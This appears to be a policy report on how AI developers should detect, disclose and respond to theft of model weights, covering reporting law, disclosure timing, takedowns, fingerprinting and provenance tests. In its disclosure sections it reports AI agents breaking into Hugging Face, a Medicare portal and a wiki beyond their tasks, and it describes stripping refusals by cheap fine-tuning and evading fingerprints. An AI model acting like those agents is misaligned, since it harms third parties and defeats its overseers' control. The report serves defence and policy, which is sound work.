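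An American delay does not postpone the European reports. Those reports are confidential, but by filing them the developer would tell officials in Brussels about an intrusion that the Justice Department wanted to keep quiet. The code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define the term. The developer should raise the conflict with both governments early, since the AI Office is more likely to accept a brief first report than no report.

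Suppose that in August a criminal group uses the stolen copy to help with an attack that injures people. The state deadlines would start to run only once the developer had grounds to connect the attack to its model. It would then have 72 hours to report in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. Few attackers reveal which model they used, so the connection might depend on police evidence that the developer never sees.

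Apart from the Pentagon clause, none of the duties certain to apply in this example requires the developer to report to an American security agency. The AI Office could learn on day 8 that an American company's best model had been stolen, and shareholders on day 9, while the NSA and CISA would hear nothing unless the developer chose to tell them. The final CIRCIA rule may close much of this gap.

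No statute described here would require a smaller developer to notify anyone of a theft if it is unlisted, sells only in the United States, does no defence work and loses only weights. Such a developer might still hold a model that a foreign government wants.

Poor logging has a similar effect. A developer without read logs or flow records would find nothing on day 3 or day 12, and could truthfully say that it had not become aware of an incident. Only rules that require adequate security in advance, such as Article 55, put any pressure on that developer, and regulators would first have to learn that there was an incident to report.

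## Whether developers should tell the public

Most legally required reports of a weight theft go to regulators, who keep them confidential. Unless the developer is a listed company or personal data has leaked, the public will probably hear of the theft only if the developer chooses to announce it. Recent arguments about when developers should announce incidents have concerned other kinds of incident, mainly cases where a hacker copied research discussions at OpenAI and where AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

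### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023. The public found out in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two unnamed people. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reprints the article.

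According to those two people, the executives did not tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI.

OpenAI's belief about who the hacker was is the weaker reason, because the company formed it without asking the agency best placed to check, then used it to justify not asking. The argument about customers follows the logic of data-breach laws, which don't cover what a thief could do with stolen research.

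Keeping a suspected theft from the public was easier to defend in mid-2024 than it would be now. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. Less than two years later, Anthropic withheld a model from general release because of its hacking ability.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the dismissal was political. An OpenAI spokesperson said his security concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Outsiders could not judge this dispute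 while the breach was secret, and they still know little about what the hacker read.

### What disclosure can achieve

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published preliminary findings, arguing that this would help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do. But a developer can often help defenders privately, by warning a software maker about a flaw or giving rival developers the intruder's network addresses. A public announcement matters most for people the developer can't identify. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, that includes almost everyone who runs software, and the announcement could prompt them to install security updates sooner.

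Policymakers also need to know how often thefts happen. California, New York and Illinois wrote laws about stolen weights without a publicly confirmed case to learn from. A few voluntary announcements would not show how often thefts occur, because companies choose which cases to announce. When OpenAI released six reports of model misbehaviour in September, it similarly warned readers not to infer from them how common such behaviour was. Measuring frequency requires every developer to report every case above some threshold, though the reports could go to a confidential register.

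Private disclosure puts less pressure on companies, since a company that hides its breaches from the public avoids criticism from customers, investors and journalists. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters found that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026 and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

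SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers exposed the takeover by finding roughly 17,000 posts and rebuilding deleted pages from the site's edit history. A copied checkpoint leaves no such trail on a public website, so if a developer hides a weight theft, outsiders will probably learn of it only through a leak from the developer's staff or from the thief.

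### Reasons to wait

| Reason | When it stops applying |
|---|---|
| An announcement warns the intruder | After eviction |
| It shows other attackers a weakness | After the fix, or at once if the announcement leaves out the method |
| It spoils intelligence work | When the agency agrees, which may be never |
| It harms the company on facts that may be wrong | When investigators confirm or rule out a theft, which may also be never |
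| It discourages companies from looking for breaches | Only if companies that look and report fare better than those that don't |

The first two reasons justify a delay of days or weeks, and a developer can shorten it by announcing the theft before disclosing the method. OpenAI did something similar in July. Its first statement described the flaw its agents had used but didn't name the product, and a week later it identified the product as Artifactory.

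Intelligence agencies have a stronger case for secrecy, because an announcement could end an operation that might identify the thief. But secrecy does little harm to the agency and mostly harms people who might have protected themselves had they known. It therefore makes sense to require the agency to renew its request for secrecy regularly and give a reason each time.

Uncertainty about whether weights were stolen makes it hard to decide when to tell the public. Suppose one in ten suspected thefts is real. A developer that announced every suspected theft immediately would raise nine false alarms for each real one, and people would learn to ignore its announcements. If it waited for proof, and could prove only half the thefts from its logs, the public would never hear about the other half.

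The most serious long-term objection to disclosure may be that it discourages developers from looking for thefts, because a developer with poor logs has less to announce. Nobody involved in the recent cases appears to have publicly given this as a reason for silence, and few companies would want to admit to that motive.

### OpenAI's statements about Hugging Face

Hugging Face had already gone public and told law enforcement when OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping quiet. Its statement named one of the models, described the test the models were taking and outlined how they got into Hugging Face.

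Critics wanted more disclosure. According to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked the company to share far more so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, posted 13 points that needed exploring, including whether the models had colluded. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and the release of the attack's details for the industry to study.

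OpenAI answered some of this on 28 July, when it disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The full technical report came on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. Releasing the facts in stages worked fairly well, but it also led OpenAI to explain motive too early, a mistake developers should avoid after a theft. The first statement claimed that "all evidence suggests" the models were fixated on solving the test, which METR later disputed.

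Security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the July statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". An announcement of stolen weights could invite the same suspicion, since it implies that the model was worth stealing. A developer can reduce this suspicion by not praising the model in the statement.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. It obtained non-public aggregate statistics and file names but no personal records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from documents tabled in parliament.

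| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff open the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
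| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announces it |

The flaw let anyone send commands to the server without a password, and it stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. About five of those days were due to the agency. Waiting left a public system exposed, which is the strongest evidence in any of these cases for telling the affected party early.

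Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before disclosing the breach. He now thought it "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written to it.

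Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had used an unacceptable channel. But his government also waited until nine days after the portal went offline to make its announcement, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, gave much the same reason as Kwon. She said that officials hadn't been confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

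The case also bears on whether disclosing breaches discourages companies from looking for them. OpenAI found the breach because it searched, and by October it was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing its records and had notified more than 100 organisations. It then faced a government task force, a possible criminal inquiry and a public hearing. A company that never searched would have avoided this. Still, much of the official anger was about the delay and the email address, both of which OpenAI could have avoided. It later alerted New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. If governments treat prompt reports more leniently than late ones, companies will have less reason to stop searching.

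### Confidential reports with later publication

A developer can tell the government at once and the public later. The European code already provides for the first step but sets no date for telling the public. OpenAI said in September that it was working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for reporting mistakes and near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took it over in 1976. NASA removes names before publishing reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can normally avoid a penalty. The scheme has collected more than two million reports. Protection from punishment would probably help with AI developers too, but anonymity would not, because there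 are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, and readers could quickly guess which company had lost a model.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee a prompt report either. Australian auditors found that Services Australia reported 117 of 165 personal data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the portal. The two duties differ, since Australian law gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected data breach, but most of the agency's reports were late by any reasonable standard.

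### Sharing among developers

Developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum without telling the public. This helps rivals that face the same intruder, but it doesn't warn hospitals or banks that a thief might attack with the stolen model. Voluntary sharing can also decline. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated exchange had fallen by 93% in two years, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

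Another weakness is that disclosure can be slow. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have all reported incidents involving their AI agents months after the incidents happened, according to The Indian Express. A company that is slow to tell the public may be just as slow to tell its competitors.

### An independent review board

The precedent here is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. It can compel evidence, and it usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month but takes a year or more to reach its conclusions. Plaintiffs can't use those conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, so companies have less to fear from cooperating.

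The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2021, tried to apply this approach to computer breaches. Its best-known success was its review of the Storm-0558 intrusion. Microsoft corrected its account of the stolen key only after the Board repeatedly asked about it, which suggests that an outside body can get information that customers and journalists can't.

But the Board couldn't compel anyone to testify, and it didn't control its own agenda. The order that created it called for it to review the SolarWinds intrusion first, but it never did. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were examining Salt Typhoon. A board for AI developers would need legal power to compel testimony and protection from dismissal. It would also need other incidents to review, such as intrusions by AI agents, because no theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed.

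OpenAI's use of METR and Redwood was a partial substitute for a statutory board, but a board could set its own terms and publish without the company's redactions.

### Fixed intervals

Security researchers have settled a similar dispute about software flaws by setting deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that finds flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing details. In 2020 the team said that makers had fixed almost 98% of the flaws it reported in time. OpenAI also aims to publish simple cases of misaligned model behaviour within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

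OpenAI's framework sets no timetable for complex cases. OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have been one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), and a theft of weights by an agent surely would be too. The framework doesn't cover theft by a human, because that isn't model misbehaviour.

A disclosure deadline can limit how long a developer or an agency keeps a theft of weights secret, although, unlike with a software flaw, nobody can repair the loss before publication. One workable rule would require a public notice within 30 days of evicting the intruder or within 90 days of when investigators could not rule out that the weights had been taken, whichever comes first. A named official could extend the 90 days once, by 30, for a written reason. The resulting maximum of 120 days would match how long the Attorney General can delay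 a listed company's filing.

The deadline for telling the public should run from the first suspicion of theft, because a developer who could wait for proof would have a reason not to look for it. The notice would name the model, give the dates, list which copies of the weights investigators had checked, and state whom the developer had told. It could leave out the method if the flaw was still unfixed. If a suspected theft turned out not to be one, the developer would publish a dated correction.

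## What can be done once the theft is confirmed

Replacing keys and removing the intruder protect a developer's other models but do nothing about the stolen copy. The developer can still try to stop that copy from spreading, make it harder to use, and prepare the people it might harm. No leading developer is publicly known to have had to do this, so the evidence on these measures comes from leaks of smaller models, thefts of other digital secrets, and laboratory tests.

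### What the thief can run

To run a stolen model, a thief needs the weights, code that performs the calculations, a tokenizer and enough hardware. The tokenizer is a small file that converts text into the numbers a model reads and converts the model's output back into text. Developers often save the tokenizer and a description of the architecture next to the checkpoint, so a thief who copies the whole folder may get everything except the hardware.

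Writing the code to run stolen weights is a modest obstacle. About a week after Meta's LLaMA models leaked in March 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published a program that ran the smallest one on a laptop. Meta had already published its own code for the models, so writing code for a closed model with an unusual design would take longer.

The hardware is affordable too. Three of the eight-GPU servers described earlier could hold a model the size of Kimi K3. Renting them at $2.50 per GPU-hour costs $60 an hour, or $1,440 a day. Serving millions of users or continuing the training would take far more hardware.

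In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". The same applies to a stolen closed model. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 on further training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and it then refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

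| Safeguard | Does it protect against a stolen copy? |
|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Only until the thief removes them |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Partly; the thief has to supply what is missing |
| Separate filters on requests and answers | No |
| Identity checks, usage limits and account bans | No |
| Monitoring and reports to the authorities | No |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | No |

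The second row is the most promising. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text related to biological threats from the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, though they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. A developer has to filter the data before training, and nobody has shown that filtering works as well on a frontier model.

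The loss of monitoring may matter most. According to CBS News, Anthropic was able to discover, partly because it runs the service itself, that people had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts, but nobody would see the same requests to a stolen copy.

### Know-how taken with the weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in their RAND report of 20 July 2026, compare stealing weights with stealing algorithmic insights. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen training method gives the thief nothing to run but can be applied to one model after another.

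The value of a stolen insight depends on who has it. A criminal group with no training cluster can do little with a training recipe except sell it, but a large rival developer could use it in its next training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have made every later language model they trained easier to use.

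Weights lose value faster than some insights. The RAND team's estimates of algorithmic and hardware progress imply that the effective computing power behind frontier models grows about 15-fold each year, so a stolen model soon falls behind. An insight may stay useful for weeks or years, depending on how quickly others discover it.

After a theft, a developer can list the code, documents and chat channels the intruder reached, then rank the insights in them by how long they are likely to stay useful and how easily a rival could apply them. Restricting each group of staff to its own project makes the list shorter and more reliable. The developer can't recover an insight, but it can stop assuming that rivals lack it. The RAND framework relies on the judgement of 20 experts and does not measure what any particular theft would cost.

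### Three earlier leaks

NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and generating anime-style images, announced in October 2022 that someone had broken into its code repositories. Its statement mentioned proprietary software and source code, but the leaked files also contained the weights of its image models. The files spread over BitTorrent, where downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so no central site could remove them. Hobbyists soon ran the models at home and are widely thought to have merged them into popular free ones. NovelAI stayed in business and released better models.

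This looks like a theft of weights, but the *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed cases. The report may have considered only more capable models, or may not have counted a theft as confirmed without a clearer statement from the company.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, and GitHub removed a tool for downloading the files, but the BitTorrent copies remained. In March, Stanford researchers turned the smallest model into a passable chatbot for under $600. In June two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, asked Meta to explain the leak. In July Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

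The Mistral case began in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) cites it as a proprietary model that its owner had shared privately for early access. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model retrained from Llama 2. He didn't demand its removal, and suggested on the model's page that the poster credit Mistral. Users converted the files into a format suited to further training and published their own variants.

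All three leaks were public, so they are a poor guide to a theft by a state service, which would keep the files to itself.

### Limiting spread

A developer's first response to a public leak is to demand that hosting sites take the files down. American copyright law protects a site from liability if it promptly removes files that an owner identifies as infringing, so most sites comply. The demand is open to challenge because copyright requires a human author, and an algorithm produces the weights. No American court appears to have decided whether copyright covers weights.

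The size of the weight files gives the developer some time to get them taken down. Over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, 1 TB takes about 22 hours to download, so a site that removes the files within two or three hours stops most home users from getting a complete copy, though people with faster connections will have finished. A takedown demand confirms that the files are genuine, which may attract more downloaders, so the developer should send demands to all the main hosts at once.

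A hosting site can compare uploads with a list of the stolen files' hashes, which the developer can share without revealing the weights. But hashes of the originals would not have matched the Mistral files, because those were compressed. A better check would also compare the dimensions of each layer and a sample of the values. No major hosting site appears to have announced such a check for stolen weights.

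Trade secret law is a firmer basis for a court order than copyright, because it protects valuable secrets regardless of how the owner produced them. But publication can end that protection. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had posted software for unlocking DVDs, partly because so many copies were already online. A court order is most useful against a known insider or a company that has the files but hasn't published them, and is of little use against an anonymous thief or a foreign intelligence service.

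### Limiting use

The developer can tell cloud providers which accounts and addresses the thief used, and give them the sizes, hashes and layer dimensions of the stolen files. A provider can act on the account details immediately, but it normally can't inspect what a customer runs, and confidential computing would hide the workload completely. There is no published case of a cloud provider finding a stolen frontier model this way.

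Sanctions are slow, and someone has to name the thief first. The United States sanctioned Linwei Ding's start-up more than three years after the copying that led to his conviction. Sanctions could deter a company from selling a product that runs on stolen weights if it wants American customers or banks. There is no evidence that they stop anyone from using stolen weights privately.

Chip export controls limit how much a thief can do with a model. A group can run one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 on 24 suitable GPUs, but needs 24,000 to run a thousand copies, so controls can hold back a large campaign but not a single careful operation. Even for training, where computing power matters more, their effect is disputed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to public reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the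 training compute. They add that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for its final training run left out earlier research, and that analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

### Limiting harm

An earlier theft shows that a warning can protect those who act on it. In 2017 the NSA reportedly told Microsoft about a Windows flaw after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health service organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported Windows.

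A stolen model is harder to defend against because the thieves can use it to look for new flaws in any software. But the developer has the same model and can search first. It could run the model on widely used software, report the flaws privately, and give the software makers engineers or money to fix them. The bottleneck would then be the number of people who can write, test and install the fixes.

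Developers can also give defenders direct access to their models. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI first offered hacking-capable models to small groups of organisations so that they could prepare their defences. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after OpenAI's agents broke into the company, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. A developer could enlarge such a programme within days of a theft, beginning with hospitals, utilities and the maintainers of common software. However, every new member adds accounts that someone can steal. No published study appears to measure how many attacks such access prevents.

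If tests showed that the stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should alert national health security agencies and the companies that make DNA to order. Many of these companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and the checks work whichever model a customer used. But in 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that some screening software missed AI-redesigned versions of known toxins, and that updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. An alert could speed up such updates, though nobody has tested whether it would change the outcome after a theft.

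### Revising risk assessments and release plans

Many safety assessments assume that the developer can monitor users, ban them and correct the model. For the stolen copy, the developer has to repeat the assessment without those assumptions and with the model's refusals removed. It may already have some of the results if it tested such a version before release. The new assessment should determine how urgently the developer warns outsiders.

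The developer should also reassess its live service. A thief with the weights can search privately for prompts that defeat the model's refusals, then use them on the developer's product, which runs the same weights. The separate filters help unless the thief took them too. Later models built from the stolen one may share its weaknesses, so the developer should retest them.

If the developer had withheld the model because of its hacking ability, the restriction still keeps it from criminals other than the thief. But defenders outside the access programme may now face an attacker who has a tool they lack. That is a reason to admit more defenders to the programme, but not to publish the weights, which would give the model to every attacker. The developer may also want to bring forward its next model to recover its lead. That would be a mistake if the flaw that let the thief in is still open,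 because the next checkpoint could be stolen too and would be more valuable.

### Tests on the weights

A stolen copy may turn up as a downloadable model or behind someone else's service. If the developer can get the suspect files, it can compare them directly with its own weights. Training starts from random numbers, and later changes to the weights usually leave a measurable trace of those numbers.

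*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models that identified every related pair. The tests gave exact p-values (the chance of seeing so strong a resemblance between unrelated models) and worked even after long fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). They did not work if someone might have changed a model's architecture or deliberately evaded detection. A substitute test for those cases still separated related from unrelated models in practice, but without exact p-values.

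*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested three ways of comparing weights, and all three perfectly separated a model's descendants from unrelated models, even after further training or the removal of up to 70% of the weights. One simply measures how closely the two sets of weights point in the same direction. But the models tested had only about 30 million parameters, roughly 1/33,000 as many as a trillion-parameter model.

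### Planted fingerprints

When the suspect model is only available as a service, the developer has to identify it by its answers. To make this easier, the developer can plant a marking in its own model during training, such as a fixed reply to an odd question.

Published fingerprint detection rates are high under favorable conditions. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) detected its fingerprint in all 57 tests and raised no false alarms on three unmarked models. Three models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a method that wrongly flagged 60% of unmarked models would still raise no false alarms on three of them about 6% of the time. *FPEdit* (2025) also reported a false-positive rate of 0%.

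Further training can erase a fingerprint, and published results differ on which fingerprints survive. In *DNF* (2026), two further rounds of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples each reduced the success rate of the HashChain fingerprint to 0%, while Instructional Fingerprinting stayed at 100%. *KinGuard* (2026) found a version of Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable after fine-tuning. In *DNF*, Instructional Fingerprinting also survived merging, which blends the weights of two models, on a Mistral model, but in *KinGuard* it quickly disappeared after merging on Llama 2. A developer would therefore have to test its fingerprint on its own model.

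*ForgetMark* (2026) instead marks a model by making it unlearn chosen facts, but the facts gradually return as training continues. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the mark over many answers and adds an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a scratched CD play. Its mark largely survived four methods of merging the marked model with others, with some loss when the marked model made up only a small part of the merged model.

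These are mostly accidental changes. Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host who has the weights and wants to hide their origin. Eight schemes, including FPEdit, failed on every fingerprint query, one failed on 94% and one on 65%. The models remained useful. A planted fingerprint can catch a careless reseller, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that a capable thief isn't using the weights.

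### Tests on outputs alone

A developer that planted no identifying marker in its model can look for distinctive behavior that arose in ordinary training. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently chooses the same wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom does. The suspect model gets each question with the options in four different orders. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, which any good model might give.

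The test covered 770 pairs from 56 public models. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the method identified 87.8% of related pairs, against 7% to 19% for four older methods. These figures somewhat overstate its advantage, because the older methods did worse when the original and the suspect received questions in different formats. When the formats matched, the best older method identified 81.6%, against 89.8% for the newer one. One of the four comes from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which compares a suspect's next words with those of the original and of unrelated models.

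Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most matches in a wide search can be wrong. A developer that tests 500 services, one of which runs the stolen model, should expect about five false alarms and has an 88% chance of detecting the real one. Any single match therefore has only about a 15% chance of being correct. Zhang and colleagues warn against accusing anyone based on their score alone, and they didn't test hosts trying to evade detection.

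*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data to test whether a model is connected to a developer's training run. A model retains text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. If the developer shuffled its data, only a model connected to that run should show the same pattern. The method needs no advance marking, and only the developer has to know the order.

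On more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models that escaped detection because further training had badly damaged them. The test also needed more queries as training continued. After 544 billion further tokens of training, it took 64 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. After 2.3 trillion, it took 256 million to get below 10⁻⁴.

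Identifying a stolen model is much harder from published text alone, without access to the model. The cheaper method needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. A stronger one needs only a few hundred, but the developer must retrain the last part of its model several times on reshuffled data. For a 90-day run at $6 million a day, each repeat of the last 1% costs $5.4 million. In small-scale tests, the stronger method also stopped working once someone fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as the original training used.

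### When a match means distillation

Finding the fingerprint in a model's answers may not mean that anyone stole the weights, because a model can also pick it up by training on the marked model's answers. In *The Shape of Ownership*, this happened to a new model when only 5% of those answers touched the marked subject. The mark carries over because it is present in ordinary answers. Fixed replies to secret questions should pass to a distilled model less easily, but they are among the easiest marks for a thief to suppress.

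Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can resemble each other more closely than a model resembles its own descendant. Their test avoids treating that resemblance as evidence of descent, but a distilled model isn't independent of the original's training run, so a low p-value would not by itself prove that someone took the weights.

Test conditions can hide such problems. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports perfect separation after merging, but the researchers merged a Qwen3 base model with the chat version derived from it, which is an easier test than merging it with an unrelated model.

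Marking the developer's answers could help distinguish a stolen model from a distilled one. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) slightly biases the words a developer's service chooses, so that a model trained on its answers acquires the same bias. At equal answer quality, it reached a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an earlier method. The service adds the bias as it writes, so the bias isn't in the stored weights. A suspect model that shows the bias probably learned from the developer's answers, while one that lacks it but carries a fingerprint planted in the weights looks more like a stolen copy. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and a p-value of 0.01 is too weak to support a public accusation on its own. The developer would still want the suspect's weights, because a distilled model normally starts from different random numbers, and comparing the weights should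 show that.

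## How ready developers are, and how readiness can be tested

Most steps in a response depend on something the developer set up beforehand, such as read logs, a tested way to cut egress, or a fingerprint in the weights. Outsiders have little evidence about whether leading developers have made these preparations. The evidence includes the companies' own documents, a few outside judgements, and two break-ins in 2026 by security researchers who reached internal systems but not weights.

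### What developers have published

The safety frameworks that set out how developers will handle dangerous capabilities mostly cover preventing weight theft, not responding to it. Anthropic went furthest on response. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, it promised to write procedures for a security incident involving model weights and to run exercises on them. It also listed laying traps for attackers as a monitoring measure. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the procedures or the results of any exercise, and it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

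Anthropic planned an in-house security team with expertise in incident response and advanced persistent threats, according to NBC LA's *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. By spring 2025 it had built that team and an executive risk council, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Anthropic's office sweeps for hidden devices look more sensible since October 2026, when the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in the USB port of a television in an executive meeting room, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

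When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights and blocked suspicious traffic. It called these controls preliminary and did not publish the limit. The security standard it applied to the model did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI committed in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework to have on-call staff watch security logs around the clock. In the system card for GPT-5, a safety document published that August, it mentioned detection tools built specifically for weight theft, and teams for detection and response, threat intelligence and insider risk. Google DeepMind links dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. The Google DeepMind and xAI statements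 concern how hard theft should be, so outsiders can't infer from them how either company would respond to a theft.

None of the four appears to have published a target response time for suspected weight theft. The closest is OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts about its own agents, which it adopted after agents broke into Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that state-sponsored hackers and insiders could reach its models, and that an intruder could get a job there under a false identity. American rules require listed companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risks, but not how quickly they respond.

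Some of this secrecy is justified, because an intruder who knows the egress limit can stay under it. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from the date of a developer's last exercise.

### Outside estimates

The best-known outside estimate of security levels comes from *Security*, a talk that Lisa Thiergart gave to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation (Thiergart, 2025). She estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and thought that a few advanced ones might be starting on SL4 and that some were much lower. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 within three years.

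Thiergart presented this as her own estimate and noted that no one had stated the levels publicly. She deals with the companies directly, so she probably knows more than most outsiders, but she published no method, and her group's purpose is to persuade developers to do more. The estimate is from May 2025 and may be out of date. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines and laptops, which would make it much harder to list every copy.

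Two non-profits grade developers more formally. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% for risk management, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave no company an overall safety grade above C+. Both relied mainly on what companies had published or told them, and neither graded the response to weight theft separately. A company can therefore raise its score by publishing a better document, even if it gets no faster at cutting off a thief's connection.

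### The Cathedral test of Anthropic

More direct evidence comes from Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up founded in 2026 by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report, wrote on 26 October that the company had got into Anthropic's internal systems (summarised in Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

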